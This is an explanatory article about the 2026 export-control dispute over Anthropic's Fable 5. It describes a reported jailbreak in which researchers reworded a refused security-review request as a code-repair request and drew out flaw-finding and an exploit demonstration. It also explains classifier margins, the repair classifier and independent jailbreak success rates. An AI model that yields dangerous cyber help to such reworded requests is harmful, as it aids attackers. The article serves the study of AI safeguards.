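| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | Pliny claims a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputes |
| 11 June | Amazon reports its researchers' finding to officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
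| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

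Repairing the classifier within 90 minutes would have been nearly impossible, judging by how long Anthropic took to retrain, test and install Opus 4's classifiers.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, defended the order on X the next day. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, he said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that Sacks described the order as a reluctant step and hoped Fable 5 would return soon. She also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same jailbreak. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

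A senior White House official claimed that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which retells Politico's reporting. Anthropic also accepted that the technique worked, so the claim does little to resolve the disagreement, which was about how dangerous the results were.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had analysed those risks, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and didn't have to. The article doesn't report him giving any technical findings that an outsider could check.

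Amazon has revealed even less. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often consult the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, writes in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important task is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. She says Amazon's red team helped Anthropic improve the guardrails, but she doesn't describe the original finding.

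The order covered both models, although the finding concerned only the safeguards on one of them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the approach unprecedented. Commerce cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the technology, but it required a licence for foreign users from every country. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although in published opinions it had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

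### What Amazon's researchers did

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and has a long record in vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic had asked her to assess Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She says Anthropic was not paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026).

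According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the same code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps. Anthropic adds that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one.

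It's unclear from Moussouris's account whether a classifier or the model refused the first request. But no classifier stopped the second request, and Anthropic responded by training a new one.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so both requests required much of the same work. In most earlier cases, an attacker had to disguise a forbidden request with odd spacing, a cipher or a story. The request that worked here was one that honest programmers make every day. A classifier can't determine from such a request whether the user will install the repair or use it to attack people who haven't installed it.

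Moussouris therefore rejects the word "bypass". She argues that defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called for the order to be withdrawn. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so their support can't confirm her reading of the evidence, though it shows how much they value the model.

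Anthropic tested whether the finding depended on Fable 5's special abilities. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could have repeated the comparisons.

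The comparison doesn't show whether the same rewording would also get Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that only the most capable models can detect, because Anthropic described the flaws it involved as relatively simple. A tester would have to try the technique on code whose flaws weaker models miss, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Amazon's examples were harmless better than it supports the claim that the technique was harmless.

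### Minor, narrow or universal

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets only ambiguous requests or those in the safety margin past the classifiers. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them.

The margin can make minor jailbreaks more common than serious ones. Suppose that a harmful request normally scores at least h and that the system blocks everything scoring at least t, which is lower. The safety margin is

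m = h − t.

If a disguise lowers a request's score by d, a harmful request can get through only if d is greater than m. Suppose h is 0.8, t is 0.5 and a disguise lowers scores by 0.2. A borderline request drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and gets through, but the system still blocks a harmful request because its score only drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

Real disguises lower some scores more than others. One that barely works on a harmless request might work much better on a harmful one, especially if it changes how the classifier identifies the conversation's topic. A minor jailbreak can therefore lead to a serious one, so developers have to test what other requests it works on.

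Under this scheme, Amazon's researchers did bypass the classifiers, because Anthropic itself says the technique gave access to a behaviour that the safeguards normally block as a precaution. Moussouris still has good reason to call the work ordinary defence.

Anthropic classes the bypass as minor, which seems right for most of the results, because finding flaws that other models can also find falls into its low-risk category. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. A list Anthropic published later puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 should block, so that one output looks like a small case of a narrow harmful jailbreak based on the type of request. But it added little to an attacker's abilities, since every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

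Nothing in the public descriptions suggests a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers tested one kind of task, and neither Moussouris nor Anthropic mentions malware, break-ins or any of the other activities that a universal jailbreak would unblock. The government could have been concerned even if it believed the jailbreak was narrow, because one that reliably found difficult flaws in widely used software could do great damage. But the government has not published evidence that Amazon's technique could do that.

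Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so halting a model over one would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. There was no agreed way to rate the severity of the finding, so Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks.

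### The repair

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

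Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on or how much they varied. Even with no failures, a tester would need about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%.

More data would make the 99% blocking rate more precise, but it would still cover only a fixed set of variations on one known technique. If that technique stops working, an attacker will look for another ordinary programming task that requires the model to find flaws, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how long that would take. Anthropic had seen the technique before it trained the classifier, so a high blocking rate was likely. A better test would give skilled attackers the repaired system and record how many attempts they needed to get the same results with a new technique. CAISI's tests may have included such attacks, but Anthropic reports only the researchers' overall judgment.

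The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this and promised to reduce the false positives, but gave no rate. Moussouris had predicted before the repair that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and the false positives support her prediction. She was wrong to say that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, at least for the version that Amazon reported.

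Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's comparison. Users who repeat Amazon's experiment may therefore still get similar results from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards stop them. The repair matters mainly in harder cases, where the technique might have drawn on abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

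On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the government allowed some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government could trust these users because it knew who they were, whereas Fable 5 relied on classifiers to limit what unknown users could do.

Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions set out in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main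 channels for reporting jailbreaks, and opened a HackerOne program for reports about hacking with Fable 5.

In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifiers so that they would block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. In Anthropic's illustration of the change, clearly harmful and dual-use biology requests are still blocked, and only the margin of very probably harmless requests shrinks. By the formula above, a smaller margin lets weaker disguises succeed, unless the classifier has also become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

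### An independent test of Fable 5

A study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first published in June and later revised, provides evidence from outside Anthropic and the government. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten subject areas, and some months later added Fable 5.1, the next version. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five language models used as judges rated the answer harmful.

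All three models faced two of the attacks in full. In the first, an attacking model tried several rewordings of each request and continued with only those that worked best. In the second, it reworded each request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, without seeing how the target responded.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
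| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate of repeated rewording among answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate of persuasion among answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Success rate on cybersecurity requests, both attacks | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

Fable 5's advantage under repeated rewording came mostly from not answering. The overall success rate is the share of attempts that draw an answer multiplied by the share of those answers that are harmful. For Fable 5 this was about

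0.515 × 0.0974 = 0.050,

or 5.0%, compared with 8.5% for Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 did answer, it gave harmful content nearly as often as the older model. Persuasion was different, since Fable 5 resisted it much better even in the conversations that it answered.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the classifiers. Franco sent his requests through a hosted service and doesn't give the cause of the empty responses, which could have come from a classifier, the model or the service. He also states that the study doesn't model a complete product's output filters and monitoring. Many of the requests concerned subjects that the biology and cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to cover, such as hate speech and misinformation. The study is therefore a poor test of the classifiers alone, since it mainly measures how the model and any active safeguards behaved together.

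The cybersecurity results come closest to such a test. Fable 5 gave 4 harmful answers in about 1,450 attempts, far fewer than Opus 4.8. If the service had passed blocked requests on to Opus 4.8, more of the attacks would probably have succeeded. A classifier that blocked the requests and returned nothing could explain the low rate, but so could a model that was well trained to refuse. The judges also counted every harmful answer, including any that other models would have given.

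Static disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded in 0.04% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Fable 5. In the first round, an attacker who rewrote the prompt after each refusal succeeded much more often, usually within one or two rewrites.

### Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it has released. A bypass of the cybersecurity classifiers could therefore give an attacker more capable help than it would have in June. Even where the safeguards are the same, test results from the previous model don't carry over to the new one, which may understand disguised requests that the previous model couldn't follow, or disguise its answers in new ways.

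In Franco's study, Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, and the difference was largest for persuasion. Its weakest area was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of the attacks succeeded. The cybersecurity and biology classifiers don't cover that subject, so the result reflects the model's trained refusals more than its classifiers. On cybersecurity requests, the number of harmful answers rose from 4 to 17, or only about one in 85 attempts, and neither Fable model gave any for exploit development. Franco used a newer attacking model in the second round, which may explain part of the increase. He considers the decline in robustness real but its size uncertain.

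The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the cyber capabilities that safeguards on OpenAI's newest models have to contain. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of both models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its builders had planted no route for an attacker, so the models had to find one themselves. Both Astra models solved the test, which AISI calls the hardest of its kind it has built.

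AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show how much an attacker could gain from a complete bypass, such as the universal jailbreaks AISI had found for GPT-5.6. They don't show how the public versions would behave or how well any classifier works.
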